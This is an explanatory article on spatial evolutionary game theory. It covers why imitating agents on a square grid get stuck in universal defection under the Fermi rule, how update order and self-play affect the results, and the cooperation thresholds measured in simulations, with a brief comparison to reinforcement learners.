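# Why imitating agents on a grid get stuck in universal defection, and how to compare them fairly with learning agents

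## The games, the grid and the copying rule

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when those with higher payoffs attract more imitators or leave more offspring. Much of the field concerns cooperation in social dilemmas, where each individual earns more by defecting (benefiting from others' contributions without contributing) than by cooperating, although everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect. Since the early 1990s, many researchers have studied these dilemmas by simulating thousands of simple agents on a grid. Each agent plays the dilemma with its neighbours and occasionally revises its behaviour after looking at what a neighbour earned.

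In most of these simulations, agents change their behaviour only by copying, so a population that has lost its last cooperator defects for ever. Physicists call this state absorbing because a random process can enter it but never leave. More recently, researchers have put reinforcement learners, which learn from their own rewards, on the same grids, and some report that the learners escape universal defection. The details of the game, the grid and the copying rule affect how much such a result means, and papers differ on these details more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

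### Two games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators earn the reward R each, and two defectors earn the punishment P each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns the temptation T and the cooperator earns the sucker's payoff S. The payoffs must satisfy T > R > P > S, so a player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, getting T instead of R against a cooperator and P instead of S against a defector. Usually the payoffs must also satisfy 2R > T + S, so that players who take turns exploiting each other earn less than steady cooperators.

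Most grid studies reduce the four payoffs to one variable by fixing R = 1 and P = S = 0. They write the remaining payoff, T, as b and usually vary it between 1 and 2.

| Own choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | 0 |
| Defect | b | 0 |

This is a borderline prisoner's dilemma because P and S are equal. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, keep to the strict definition by setting the sucker's payoff just below zero and letting it approach zero. The tie hardly matters to an agent that copies, but it matters more to one that tries actions out for itself, because in this version a lone cooperator among defectors earns the same payoff as it would by defecting.

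Each agent plays every neighbour and adds up its payoffs. With n cooperating neighbours, a cooperator earns n and a defector earns nb.

The public goods game extends the dilemma from pairs to groups. Each cooperator pays 1 into a common pool, and defectors pay nothing. The pool grows by a factor r, and all G members of the group then share it equally, whether they contributed or not. An agent's payoff from one group is

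payoff = r × N / G − s,

where N is the number of cooperators in the group, the agent included, and s is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, call r the enhancement factor; other authors write "multiplication factor" or "synergy factor" for the same number. Some papers, among them the review *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), count only the other cooperators in N, and a "+1" then appears in the cooperator's payoff. The payoffs themselves are the same.

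A contributor gets back r/G of the unit it contributes, so contributing lowers its own payoff when r is below G and raises it when r is above G, no matter what the others do. For groups of five, this own-payoff threshold is r = 5.

*Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2013) describes the spatial version of the game, in which each agent belongs to several overlapping groups. On a square grid, each agent plays in five groups, one centred on itself and one on each of its four neighbours. Its total payoff is the sum over all five, so it depends on the choices of thirteen agents, some of them two steps away. With r = 4, if everybody cooperates, each agent earns 4 × 5/5 − 1 = 3 from each group, or 15 in total. A single defector in that population earns 4 × 4/5 = 3.2 from each group, or 16 in total. The gain of 1 from defecting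 equals 5 − r and is the same whatever the other agents choose. If everybody defects, everybody earns 0.

### The grid

The standard grid is a square lattice with L rows and L columns and one agent on every site. Its edges are usually periodic, meaning the right edge connects to the left and the top to the bottom, so every agent has the same number of neighbours. *Effects of strategy-migration direction and noise in the evolutionary spatial prisoner's dilemma* (2009) uses a 200 by 200 grid, which is a common size, though work that needs precise measurements uses much larger grids.

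Most studies use one of two neighbourhoods. An agent's von Neumann neighbourhood consists of the four agents directly above, below, left and right of it. Its Moore neighbourhood also includes the four diagonal agents, for a total of eight. Both extend to longer ranges, and *Other types of neighborhoods and other decision rules*, a chapter of an online modelling textbook, gives code for either at any range.

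The choice between four and eight neighbours affects both the number of partners and whether the network contains triangles. With four, no two neighbours of an agent are neighbours of each other, so there are no triangles, but with eight there are many. Szolnoki and colleagues point out that public goods groups blur this difference, because two agents who are not adjacent still affect each other's payoff if they belong to the same group.

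### The Fermi rule

The most common copying rule is named after the Fermi function in physics, which has the same S-shaped curve. One update works as follows.

1. Pick an agent X at random from the whole grid.
2. Pick one of X's neighbours, Y, at random.
3. Work out the total payoff of each from the games it plays with its own neighbours.
4. Let X copy Y's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp((X's payoff − Y's payoff)/K)). Otherwise X keeps its own.

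The noise parameter K sets how large a payoff difference must be to reliably determine whether copying occurs. If X and Y already share a strategy, the update changes nothing.

Simulators count time in Monte Carlo steps, each consisting of as many updates as there are agents. Every agent gets one chance to copy per step on average, but because agents are drawn at random, about 37% get no chance in a given step and some get two or more. In some papers X imposes its strategy on Y instead of copying Y's. The two versions are equivalent on a grid where everyone has the same number of neighbours, because every ordered pair of neighbours is equally likely to be drawn.

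For an example update, suppose b = 1.6 and each agent has four neighbours. X defects and has one cooperating neighbour, Y, so X earns 1.6. Y has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2. X's payoff minus Y's is −0.4.

- At K = 0.1 the exponent is −4 and exp(−4) is about 0.018, so X turns cooperator with probability 1/1.018, or 98%.
- At K = 0.5 the exponent is −0.8 and exp(−0.8) is about 0.449. The probability falls to 1/1.449, or 69%.

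If the draw had picked Y first and X as its model, Y would have become a defector with probability 2% at K = 0.1 and 31% at K = 0.5. The probabilities of X copying Y and of Y copying X always add up to one.

If X copies Y, it becomes a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour, and its payoff falls from 1.6 to 1. This happens because the copying rule compares X's payoff with what Y earned in a different neighbourhood. An agent that went by its own payoff alone would have had no reason to switch, and this accounts for much of the difference between imitators and learners.

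The table gives the probability of copying for a few payoff differences, including a very noisy case.

| Neighbour's payoff compared with one's own | K = 0.1 | K = 0.5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 lower | 0.00005 | 0.12 | 0.475 |
| 0.4 lower | 0.018 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| equal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 higher | 0.982 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 1 higher | 0.99995 | 0.88 | 0.525 |

As K approaches zero, the curve becomes a step, so agents always copy a neighbour with a higher payoff and never one with a lower payoff. The choice of X and Y is still random. Ties need care in this limit because the Fermi function gives one half for equal payoffs at every positive K, whereas a program that copies only if the neighbour earned more never copies on a tie. Ties occur at b = 1.5, for example, where a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns as much as a defector with two.

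For very large K, payoffs stop affecting who copies whom. *The Role of Noise in the Spatial Public Goods Game* (Javarone and Battiston, 2016) describes the result as a coin flip, where X copies Y with probability one half whatever the value of r. This is the voter model, a standard model of opinion spreading, in which a strategy's chance of taking over the grid equals its share at the start.

In the public goods game with groups of five, Szolnoki and colleagues found that cooperators survive at steadily lower r as noise falls. In the Prisoner's Dilemma on the four-neighbour grid, by contrast, Szabó and colleagues found that cooperators withstand the most temptation at a moderate level of noise and lose that advantage when noise is very low or very high. They attribute this to the grid's lack of triangles.

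A high K makes agents copy neighbours with lower payoffs more often, but they still copy only strategies that some neighbour holds, so this noise is not mutation. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* calls such copying rules non-innovative for the same reason.

Values of K also can't be compared directly across papers. Szolnoki and colleagues use the formula above but quote the ratio K/G, so their 0.1 for groups of five means K = 0.5. Perc and colleagues divide the payoff difference by G times K, so their K = 0.1 is the same as K = 0.5 here. The textbook chapter uses average payoffs per partner and an "intensity of selection" m, where a large m means little noise. With four partners, K = 0.5 corresponds to m = 8. Only the ratio of payoff difference to K matters, so the same K means less noise in a game with larger payoffs.

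### From Nowak and May to the random pairwise rule

Martin Nowak and Robert May popularised the grid model in a short 1992 paper in *Nature*. Each agent played the one-parameter game with its eight neighbours and with itself, either cooperating with all of them or defecting against them all. All agents then simultaneously adopted the strategy of the highest-scoring agent in their neighbourhood, themselves included. This rule, called unconditional imitation, is deterministic, so the starting pattern fixes every later one. Cooperators and defectors coexisted in shifting patterns, and for some values of b the share of cooperators reached the same final level from any starting pattern.

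A year later Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, objected to the simultaneous switching. They argued that societies seldom have a global clock, and that a simulation that imposes one may produce behaviour with no counterpart outside the computer. They repeated the experiment on a 99 by 99 grid of cooperators with one defector in the middle. With simultaneous updating they got Nowak and May's symmetrical pattern, which was still present after 217 generations. When they updated one agent at a time and changed nothing else, the whole grid was defecting within about a hundred generations. The same happened from every starting grid with at least one defector.

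The objection was sound but applied to fewer cases than it seemed to. *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates* (Saif and Gade, 2009) recounts the reply by Nowak and colleagues. They argued that cooperators survive under both synchronous and asynchronous updating over much of the range of b, and that the outcomes differ only when b is between 1.8 and 2. They also defended synchronous updating for biological cases in which a season of interaction precedes a season of reproduction. Saif and Gade tested intermediate schemes at b = 1.83 by letting each agent update with probability p at every time step. On a 60 by 60 grid, cooperation lasted only when p was above roughly 0.9, so at that temptation cooperators need nearly synchronous updating to survive.

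Random-order updating has since become the usual choice for stochastic copying rules. Perc and colleagues warn that simultaneous updating can give spurious results, especially when K is close to zero. Anyone comparing two kinds of agent should therefore use the same update order for both, or they may mistake a difference in timing for a difference in learning.

In 1998, *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, by Szabó and Tőke, brought the random pairwise rule to the grid, replacing the search for the best neighbour with a comparison between two agents. Szabó and Tőke remarked that their players need less intelligence than Nowak and May's because each looks at only one neighbour. The noise also removed the frozen symmetries of the deterministic model, and the long-run share of cooperators no longer depended on the starting pattern.

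They did keep self-play from the 1992 model, in which each agent also plays against itself. A cooperator earns 1 from that game and a defector earns 0, so self-play shifts every comparison between the two by one point in the cooperator's favour. With self-play, Y would have earned 3 instead of 2 in the worked update above, and X's chance of copying it at K = 0.5 would have been 94% instead of 69%. Szabó and colleagues later left self-play out, so critical values of b from the two versions are not comparable, even though both papers use the same matrix and Fermi function.

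### Spatial reciprocity

The benchmark for all grid results is a well-mixed population, in which anyone may meet anyone. Cooperators and defectors then face the same mix of partners. If ρ is the share of cooperators and each agent has z partners, a cooperator earns zρ on average and a defector zρb, which is always more. Under the Fermi rule Szabó and colleagues obtain

dρ/dt = −ρ(1 − ρ) tanh((defector's payoff − cooperator's payoff)/(2K)).

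The right-hand side is negative whenever both strategies are present, so cooperators die out at every finite noise level K, and K affects only how quickly they do.

On a grid, each act of copying leaves two agents with the same strategy side by side, so strategies form patches. A cooperator inside a patch of cooperators meets only other cooperators, and defectors can exploit only those on the edge. The survival of cooperators through this clustering is called spatial reciprocity, or network reciprocity. It depends on how many cooperating neighbours a cooperator on the edge can have. On a line, a cooperator next to a defector has at most one cooperating neighbour and earns at most 1, while the defector earns at least the temptation payoff b, so cooperators lose. On the square grid, a cooperator on the edge can have three cooperating neighbours and can out-earn the defector beside it, depending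 on b and the shape of the patch.

### Learners instead of imitators

All of this assumes that agents copy neighbours who earn more, but people may not behave that way. Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2019) note in *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties* that such imitation did not emerge in experiments with human players. Reinforcement learning is one alternative. A reinforcement learner estimates how much reward each of its actions brings and updates its estimates after each round using the reward it has just received. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries another at random (exploration), so it can cooperate even when none of its neighbours does.

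## Why a population of defectors cannot change

Because imitators can only copy what a neighbour already does, universal defection is permanent among them whatever the payoffs.

### The proof

Take any network in which every agent defects, and apply one update of the Fermi rule.

1. The rule picks an agent X and one of its neighbours, Y. X either keeps its own strategy or takes Y's.
2. X defects, so it can become a cooperator only by copying a Y that cooperates.
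3. Nobody cooperates, so Y defects. X therefore defects after the update whether it copies Y or not.
4. The update leaves the population as it was, so the same argument covers the next update and every later one.

The temptation b, the enhancement factor r and the noise K affect only the probability that X copies Y once the rule has picked them. Suppose X is a defector with k neighbours, of whom m cooperate. When the rule picks X, its chance of turning cooperator is

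(m/k) × (average probability of copying one of those m cooperators).

If m is 0, the product is 0 for all values of b, r and K. Agents still copy each other, but because they all defect, copying doesn't change their behavior.

The proof also works with the two strategies swapped, so all-cooperation is absorbing too. In *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026) explain that both states are absorbing because an agent changes strategy only if its role model has a different one. The proof does not depend on the Fermi function or on the order of updating. *Evolutionary potential games on lattices* (2015) notes that no type of imitation rule can recreate an extinct strategy. A population can leave a uniform state only if its rule can produce a strategy that no agent is using, as a rule with mutation can.

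A simulation of pure imitation can stop as soon as all agents use the same strategy, because none of them can change after that. If a run leaves universal defection, the program contains something besides imitation.

### Frozen agents, frozen populations and equilibria

A single defector surrounded by defectors also cannot change, but it can once a neighbour becomes a cooperator. *Social imitation vs strategic choice, or consensus vs cooperation* (Vilone, Ramasco and colleagues, 2014) tracks active links, which join agents with opposite strategies. Under imitation, only agents at the end of an active link can change. On a 200 by 200 grid with one cooperator and four neighbours per agent, there are four active links. The cooperator and its four neighbours can change at the next update, and the other 39,995 agents cannot. If cooperation spreads, active links reach some of those agents and they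 can change too. When every agent defects, there are no active links, and imitation cannot create one at any level of noise.

Universal defection is often also a game-theoretic equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could raise its own reward by switching alone. In an evolutionarily stable state, a small fraction of players who switched would earn less than the rest. *On stochastic imitation dynamics in large-scale networks* (Zino, Como and Fagnani, 2018) defines both in roughly these words. These definitions concern incentives and do not depend on the rule agents use to revise their behaviour, which alone determines whether a state is absorbing.

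In the public goods game with groups of five, the two properties come apart at the own-payoff threshold, r = 5.

| State | Nash equilibrium | Absorbing under pure imitation |
|---|---|---|
| All defect, r below 5 | yes | yes |
| All defect, r above 5 | no | yes |
| All cooperate, r below 5 | no | yes |
| All cooperate, r above 5 | yes | yes |

At r = 6, any agent in the all-defector state could raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by cooperating, even if no other agent cooperated. Imitators never do, because they have no cooperator to copy.

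*Evolutionary network games* (Cimini, 2014) studies a game in which this gap is wider. In the best-shot game, a player earns 1 if it or at least one neighbour cooperates, and cooperating costs c, which is less than 1. If everybody defects, everybody earns 0, and any player could earn 1 − c by cooperating. The agents copy neighbours who earn more than they do, with a probability proportional to the difference. A defector next to a cooperator earns 1 while the cooperator earns 1 − c, so only the cooperator can copy the other. Using an approximation that treats every neighbour as an average member of the population, the paper proves that the agents end in full defection from every start except full cooperation.

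Cimini then gave agents a probability ε of mistakenly copying a neighbour who had not earned more. When ε exceeded c, mixed populations went to full cooperation instead. A population that started in full defection stayed there at every ε, because every neighbour an agent could copy was also a defector.

A Nash equilibrium need not be absorbing either. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) analyzes a game in which citizens choose whether to commit crimes while inspectors try to deter them. The game's Nash equilibrium is a mixture of strategies, but a finite population of imitators never settles there and ends with either all citizens committing crimes or none.

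The word "equilibrium" is also confusing because some authors use it for any state that the dynamics never leave. *Evolutionary Matrix-Game Dynamics Under Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations* (2020) defines it that way and calls the two uniform states "extreme equilibrium states". *TUC-PPO* (2025), which presents a learning algorithm for the spatial public goods game, describes the Fermi rule as unable to escape "all-defectors equilibria". That is correct if the phrase means absorbing states. A reader who takes it to mean Nash equilibria will wrongly conclude, when r is above 5, that the imitators keep defecting because switching to cooperation would lower their payoff.

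An absorbing state need not be stable, because stability depends on what happens after a disturbance. The replicator equation is the standard description of imitation in an infinite well-mixed population. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* states that every Nash equilibrium is a rest point of this equation, and every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium. The rest points that are not Nash equilibria are all unstable, and each lacks at least one strategy. On the grid, Szabó and Tőke call the all-defector state stable only when b is above a threshold. Below the threshold, the state is still absorbing, but cooperators introduced from outside could spread.

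### Why finite populations end up uniform

A population that starts with both strategies may keep both for a long time. If K is above zero, such a population must still end in one of the two uniform states, provided it is finite and its network is connected.

In any mixed state of a connected network, at least one cooperator has a defecting neighbour. The next update may pick that cooperator and that neighbour, and because the Fermi function is never zero, the cooperator may copy the defector, reducing the number of cooperators by one. In a population of N agents, at most N − 1 such steps in a row lead to universal defection. Let p be the smallest probability of this sequence over all mixed states. It is tiny but above zero, because there are only finitely many states. The chance that the population is still mixed after m rounds of N − 1 updates is at most (1 − p)^m, which approaches zero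 as m grows.

The same argument works in the other direction, so a mixed population always has some chance of ending in full cooperation, though that chance can be negligible. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006) derives a formula for this probability in well-mixed populations under the Fermi rule. In one example, 20 agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, and each agent adds up its payoffs from the other 19. If payoffs had no influence, a single cooperator would take over with probability 5%. The formula gives about 0.4% at K = 100 and about 4 in a billion billion at K = 10.

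The time a population takes to become uniform depends mainly on whether the game favours a mixture of strategies. For well-mixed populations of N agents, *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* reports that this time grows only about as fast as N ln N if one strategy always earns more or if each does best against itself. It grows exponentially with N if each strategy earns more when it is rare. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, add that in such games the time also grows exponentially as noise falls.

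A mixture of strategies can therefore look permanent in a simulation when it is not. Zino and colleagues simulated populations of 2,500 and 25,000 well-mixed imitators in a game with a stable mixture, and neither population became uniform before the runs ended. Cooper, Dyer and Mohanaraj studied the Snowdrift game, in which a player does best by doing the opposite of their partner. In *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs* (2011), they proved that when everyone plays everyone, the population takes exponential time or longer to become uniform. They point out that earlier simulation studies had wrongly concluded that cooperators and defectors could coexist indefinitely in this setting.

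Vilone and colleagues measured this growth on random networks. Their agents sometimes copied a random neighbour regardless of payoff, and otherwise copied the neighbour with the highest payoff if it was higher than their own. For one set of parameters at which the two strategies coexisted, the time to reach near-uniformity grew as exp(0.0032 N), doubling with about every 217 extra agents. If the same rate held up to the 40,000 agents of a 200 by 200 grid, the wait would be about 10^51 times as long as with 3,000 agents. At the low end of their error margin, it would still be more than 10^38 times as long.

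The theorem therefore has little bearing on a typical run. A report that cooperators "survive" on a finite grid means that some remained when the simulation ended. Researchers must measure the cooperators' lifetime separately to tell a lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors from a slow decline.

### Mixtures that freeze

The proof that the population eventually becomes uniform holds only if every copying probability is above zero. If agents never copy a neighbour with a lower payoff, that condition fails, and the population can stop changing while it is still mixed.

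Unconditional imitation is the main example. Suppose agents on a square grid play their four neighbours and themselves at b = 1.2, and all cooperate except one. The defector earns 4.8 and its four neighbours earn 4 each, so it has no better-paid neighbour to copy and keeps defecting. Each of those neighbours is also next to cooperators who earn 5, more than the defector, so it keeps cooperating, and no agent ever changes strategy. According to Szabó and Tőke, the deterministic model leaves such isolated groups of defectors in fixed positions whenever b is between 1 and 4/3, though above 5/4 the groups alternately grow and shrink. Under the Fermi rule, the cooperators next to the defector may compare themselves with it instead of with a richer cooperator, so the pattern does not last.

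Mixtures of strategies can stop changing in well-mixed populations too. *Imitation, internal absorption and the reversal of local drift* (2010) gives an example from the Hawk-Dove game (also called the Snowdrift game), with 100 players who never copy anyone with a lower payoff. At 51 hawks and 49 doves, both strategies earn the same payoff and all copying stops. Every population that starts with both strategies ends up at this mixture.

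A population can also stay mixed without freezing. Takiguchi and Nemoto studied the public goods game at K = 0 on random networks with four neighbours per agent, where each agent's payoff came only from the group centred on itself. With r above 5, a lone defector earns more than the cooperators around it, so one of them eventually copies it. Each of the two defectors now has one fewer contributor in its group and earns less than its cooperating neighbours, so one of the two switches back. Defection therefore moves through the network, one or two agents at a time. When two of these clusters of defectors meet, they merge, until only one cluster is left, and that one never dies out. The uniform states are still absorbing at K = 0, but the population may never reach either.

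### One cooperator among defectors

A population with a single cooperator is the smallest change from universal defection. It is easy to calculate what happens next, and the result gives an idea of how much one cooperator, accidental or deliberate, can achieve among imitators.

Let Δ be how much more a defecting neighbour earns than the cooperator. On the standard grid, all four neighbours earn the same amount. An update changes the population in one of two ways.

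- The rule picks the cooperator, with probability 1/N, and it copies a defector with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/K)). Cooperation is then extinct.
- The rule picks one of the four neighbours, with probability 4/N, that neighbour picks the cooperator as its model, with probability 1/4, and it copies with probability 1/(1 + exp(Δ/K)). There are then two cooperators.

The two probabilities add up to 1/N, so something happens after one Monte Carlo step on average. Dividing the second by the first gives

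chance that a neighbour copies the cooperator / chance that the cooperator vanishes = exp(−Δ/K).

Traulsen and colleagues obtained the same ratio for well-mixed populations with any number of cooperators.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperator earns nothing from its neighbours and each of them earns b from it, so Δ = b. With Szabó and Tőke's self-play, the cooperator also earns 1 from itself, which reduces Δ to b − 1.

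In the public goods game, the cooperator is the only contributor in all five of its groups, so it earns 5 × (r/5 − 1) = r − 5. A defecting neighbour shares two of those groups with it, the one centred on the cooperator and the one centred on the neighbour, and earns r/5 from each. The lead is

Δ = 2r/5 − (r − 5) = 5 − 3r/5.

At r = 4.4 this is 2.36, so at K = 0.5 the ratio is exp(−4.72), or about 0.009. The cooperator is about 112 times as likely to vanish as to be copied by a neighbour.

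| Game | Δ | Ratio at K = 0.5 | Ratio at K = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, b = 1.6, with self-play | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.0025 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, b = 1.6, without self-play | 1.6 | 0.041 | 0.0000001 |
| Public goods game, r = 4.4 | 2.36 | 0.009 | 0.00000000006 |
| Public goods game, r = 6 | 1.4 | 0.061 | 0.0000008 |

At r = 6 the cooperator earns 1, which is more than it would earn by defecting, but its neighbours earn 2.4 without contributing. An imitator compares itself with them and usually switches to defection, even though this lowers its payoff. The neighbours earn more until r reaches 25/3, or about 8.3. Between r = 5 and 8.3, an agent that follows its own payoff would keep cooperating, while an imitator would tend to stop. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) makes a related point about well-mixed populations whose members differ, where a player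 may copy a high earner without considering whether the same strategy would work as well for itself.

Self-play matters even more if a neighbour does copy the cooperator. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with self-play, two adjacent cooperators earn 2 each and the defectors beside them earn b, so the cooperators now earn more if b is below 2. Without self-play, the two cooperators earn only 1 each, which is still less than the defectors earn. Larger and more compact clusters can do better, but a lone cooperator rarely lasts long enough to start one.

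### Imitators on a ring

Cooper and colleagues proved that agents arranged in a ring reach universal defection quickly and then stay there. In their model, each agent plays its two neighbours, and then all agents update at once. Each picks one neighbour at random and, if that neighbour earned more, copies it with a probability proportional to the payoff difference. Mutual cooperation gives each agent a payoff of 1, and mutual defection gives 0.

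Agents change strategy only at the ends of unbroken runs of cooperators. A cooperator there earns at most 1 + S and the defector beside it earns at least T, so the defector always earns more if T is greater than S + 1. In that case no defector ever becomes a cooperator, so runs of cooperators can only shrink, and the population reaches universal defection once the longest run has disappeared. This condition holds throughout the Prisoner's Dilemma, where T is above 1 and S is below 0, and also in the one-parameter version with b above 1.

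The time defection takes to spread round the ring depends on the starting pattern. Cooper and colleagues' theorem gives a bound proportional to the number of agents, n. Their proof gives a much shorter time for random starts, proportional to log n, because the longest run of cooperators in a random pattern is also roughly proportional to log n. In the one-parameter game at b = 1.6, a long run loses about 0.19 cooperators per generation on average. If half of 1,000 agents cooperate at random, the longest run is likely to have around ten members and to disappear within several dozen generations. If all but one cooperate, defection takes about 5,300 generations to go round the ring.

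The analysis also covers games outside the Prisoner's Dilemma. When T is below S + 1, the ring usually converges to full cooperation instead, provided it is large and starts with a fixed share of cooperators at random positions. Lasting mixtures of cooperators and defectors occur only at T = S + 1 and T = (S + 1)/2.

These proofs do not carry over directly to the Fermi rule, because under that rule a defector sometimes copies a cooperator with a lower payoff, so a run of cooperators can grow by chance. Defectors still gain ground on average whenever b is above 1. Where a long run of cooperators meets a long run of defectors, the cooperator at the border gets a payoff of 1 and the defector gets b. By the calculation used for the lone cooperator, cooperators then advance exp(−(b − 1)/K) times as often as defectors do, which is 0.30 times as often at b = 1.6 and K = 0.5.

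Cooper and colleagues left the square grid as an open problem and doubted that a similar analysis would work there. Simulation is therefore the main way to find out whether imitators on a grid reach universal defection within any practical time.

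## Finding out when cooperators die out

Researchers fix the noise K, place equal numbers of cooperators and defectors at random on the grid, and run the model until the share of cooperators stops drifting. They then average that share over a further period. Repeating this for different values of b gives a curve that falls to zero at some threshold. Repeating it for several values of K as well gives a map of the outcomes, which physicists call a phase diagram. It usually has three regions, where cooperators take over, both strategies survive, or cooperators die out.

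### Thresholds in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Szabó and Tőke measured such curves on periodic grids with 200 to 1,000 agents a side. They needed the larger grids close to the thresholds, where random fluctuations are large compared with the few cooperators or defectors left. With four neighbours and self-play, cooperators vanish once b reaches 1.8472 when K = 0.1, and 1.6644 when K = 0.5. Defectors vanish instead if the temptation is low enough. At K = 0.5 they vanish below b = 1.2687, even at values of b above 1, where defecting still earns a higher payoff against any given partner. With eight neighbours, the threshold at which cooperators vanish was below b = 1.4 at all three noise levels tested.

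Self-play has a large effect on these thresholds. Santos, Ferreira and Figueiredo (2017), in *Phase diagram and criticality of the two-dimensional prisoner's dilemma model*, simulated the four-neighbour game with and without self-play over a wide range of noise. They averaged 200 runs on grids of up to 200 × 200, letting each run settle for 100,000 steps. The last digits of their thresholds are less certain than those from larger grids.

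| Self-play | K | Defectors vanish below b = | Cooperators vanish above b = | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.1 | – | 1.8472 | Szabó and Tőke |
| yes | 0.5 | 1.2687 | 1.6644 | Szabó and Tőke |
| yes | 1 | 1.3110 | 1.6305 | Santos and colleagues |
| yes | 100 | 1.462 | 1.540 | Santos and colleagues |
| no | 1 | 0.9765 | 1.0354 | Santos and colleagues |
| no | 10 | 0.9977 | 1.0015 | Santos and colleagues |

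Without self-play, cooperators survive only if b is barely above 1. Szabó and colleagues found that the threshold value of b, above which cooperators die out, is highest at about K = 0.32. In the phase diagram of Santos and colleagues, it stays below 1.1 at every noise level. So at b = 1.6 and K = 0.5, cooperators need self-play to survive. Anyone who varies b from 1 to 2 on a four-neighbour grid without self-play will find universal defection over at least nine tenths of the range.

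The case K = 0, where agents copy only better-paid neighbours, shows where the shift comes from. A lone defector among cooperators earns 4b. Each of its neighbours has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3, or 4 with self-play. The defector earns less than they do only if b is below 3/4 without self-play, or below 1 with it. Santos and colleagues found that defectors vanish at these same values of b when K = 0.

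Self-play changes the outcome even in a well-mixed population. If ρ is the share of cooperators, a cooperator with four partners earns 4ρ + 1 on average and a defector earns 4ρb. Cooperators earn more whenever ρ is below 1/(4(b − 1)), which is 42% at b = 1.6. Rare cooperators therefore gain ground without clustering, as they would in a Snowdrift game. This helps explain why both strategies can still coexist at K = 100 with self-play, while without it the range for coexistence has almost closed at K = 10. A paper that reports cooperators surviving at b = 1.6 should state whether agents play themselves, because if they do, spatial reciprocity may not be the only reason cooperators survive.

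### The power law near extinction

As b rises towards the threshold b_c, the share of cooperators in Szabó and Tőke's simulations follows a power law:

share of cooperators ∝ (b_c − b)^β.

They measured β = 0.56 ± 0.03 at K = 0.1 and 0.59 ± 0.03 at K = 0.5. With β = 0.58, halving the distance to the threshold reduces the share of cooperators by a third, and reducing the distance to a tenth leaves the share at about a quarter of its original value. Because β is below 1, the curve gets steeper as it approaches zero, so a small change in b near the threshold changes the share of cooperators considerably.

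This exponent is typical of directed percolation, a standard model of how an activity spreads and dies out. The name comes from water seeping down through porous rock. A wet spot may wet the spots just below it, but if a whole layer is dry, everything beneath it stays dry. In the game, time corresponds to depth and cooperators to wet spots. Near the threshold, cooperators form scattered colonies that drift, split, merge and sometimes vanish, and no colony can arise where there were no cooperators.

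Many different systems have the same exponents near extinction, though their thresholds differ. Perc (2017), in *High-performance parallel computing in the classroom using the public goods game*, lists the conditions under which physicists expect directed percolation:

- The active population declines continuously to a single absorbing state.
- One positive quantity, here the share of cooperators, describes the transition.
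- Agents affect each other only over short distances.
- The system has no special symmetries and no permanent random differences between sites.

Imitators have two absorbing states, full cooperation and universal defection, which seems to violate the first condition. Villegas and Meloni (2026), in *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas*, explain why this usually does not matter. If T is above 1, a few defectors introduced into full cooperation tend to spread, so full cooperation is unstable and universal defection is the only stable absorbing state near the point where cooperators die out.

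They also ran the most extensive test so far of directed percolation under the Fermi rule. It consisted of 460 million runs, each starting with a single cooperator among defectors on a triangular grid of up to 4,096 agents a side. They fixed T at 1.1 and varied the sucker's payoff S. Cooperators could persist only if S was above 0.03754, which is outside the Prisoner's Dilemma because that game requires a negative S. At this threshold, the proportion of runs with any cooperators left fell as time^(−0.44 ± 0.01). The exponent for directed percolation in two dimensions is −0.4505. When agents instead played three-player games on every triangle, the threshold rose to 0.26239, but the exponents still agreed with directed percolation.

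Santos and colleagues found matching exponents in the Prisoner's Dilemma over a wide range of noise, both where cooperators vanish and where defectors do. At high noise, the steady share of the vanishing strategy appeared to jump at the threshold, so they had to use the decline of the share over time instead. Szabó and Tőke found that the disappearance of defectors at K = 0.1 did not follow a clean power law. They attribute this to the rates at which small groups of defectors move, split and vanish, which depend very nonlinearly on b when noise is low.

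#### Why cluster approximations fail there

Researchers can avoid some simulation with a cluster mean-field approximation. They write equations for how often each pattern of strategies occurs on a small block of sites, and assume that these frequencies determine those of larger patterns. The pair approximation uses blocks of two sites. Szabó and Tőke went up to six, which meant solving for 20 unknowns. Away from the thresholds, the results for blocks of four or more sites agreed well with simulation.

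Near extinction, the equations for blocks of four and six sites predicted that the share of cooperators falls linearly to zero, while those for five sites predicted a sudden jump. In simulations, the share followed a power law. Survival at this point depends on chance encounters between colonies that may be hundreds of sites apart, which equations for such small blocks leave out.

The error in the threshold can be large too. In the game without self-play, Szabó and colleagues found that the pair approximation puts the threshold close to b = 2 as noise approaches zero, while in simulations it approaches 1. An approximation using three-by-three blocks of sites gave the right overall shape but still differed from the simulations. These approximations help in choosing where to simulate, but they can't establish that cooperators survive near a threshold.

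### Thresholds in the public goods game

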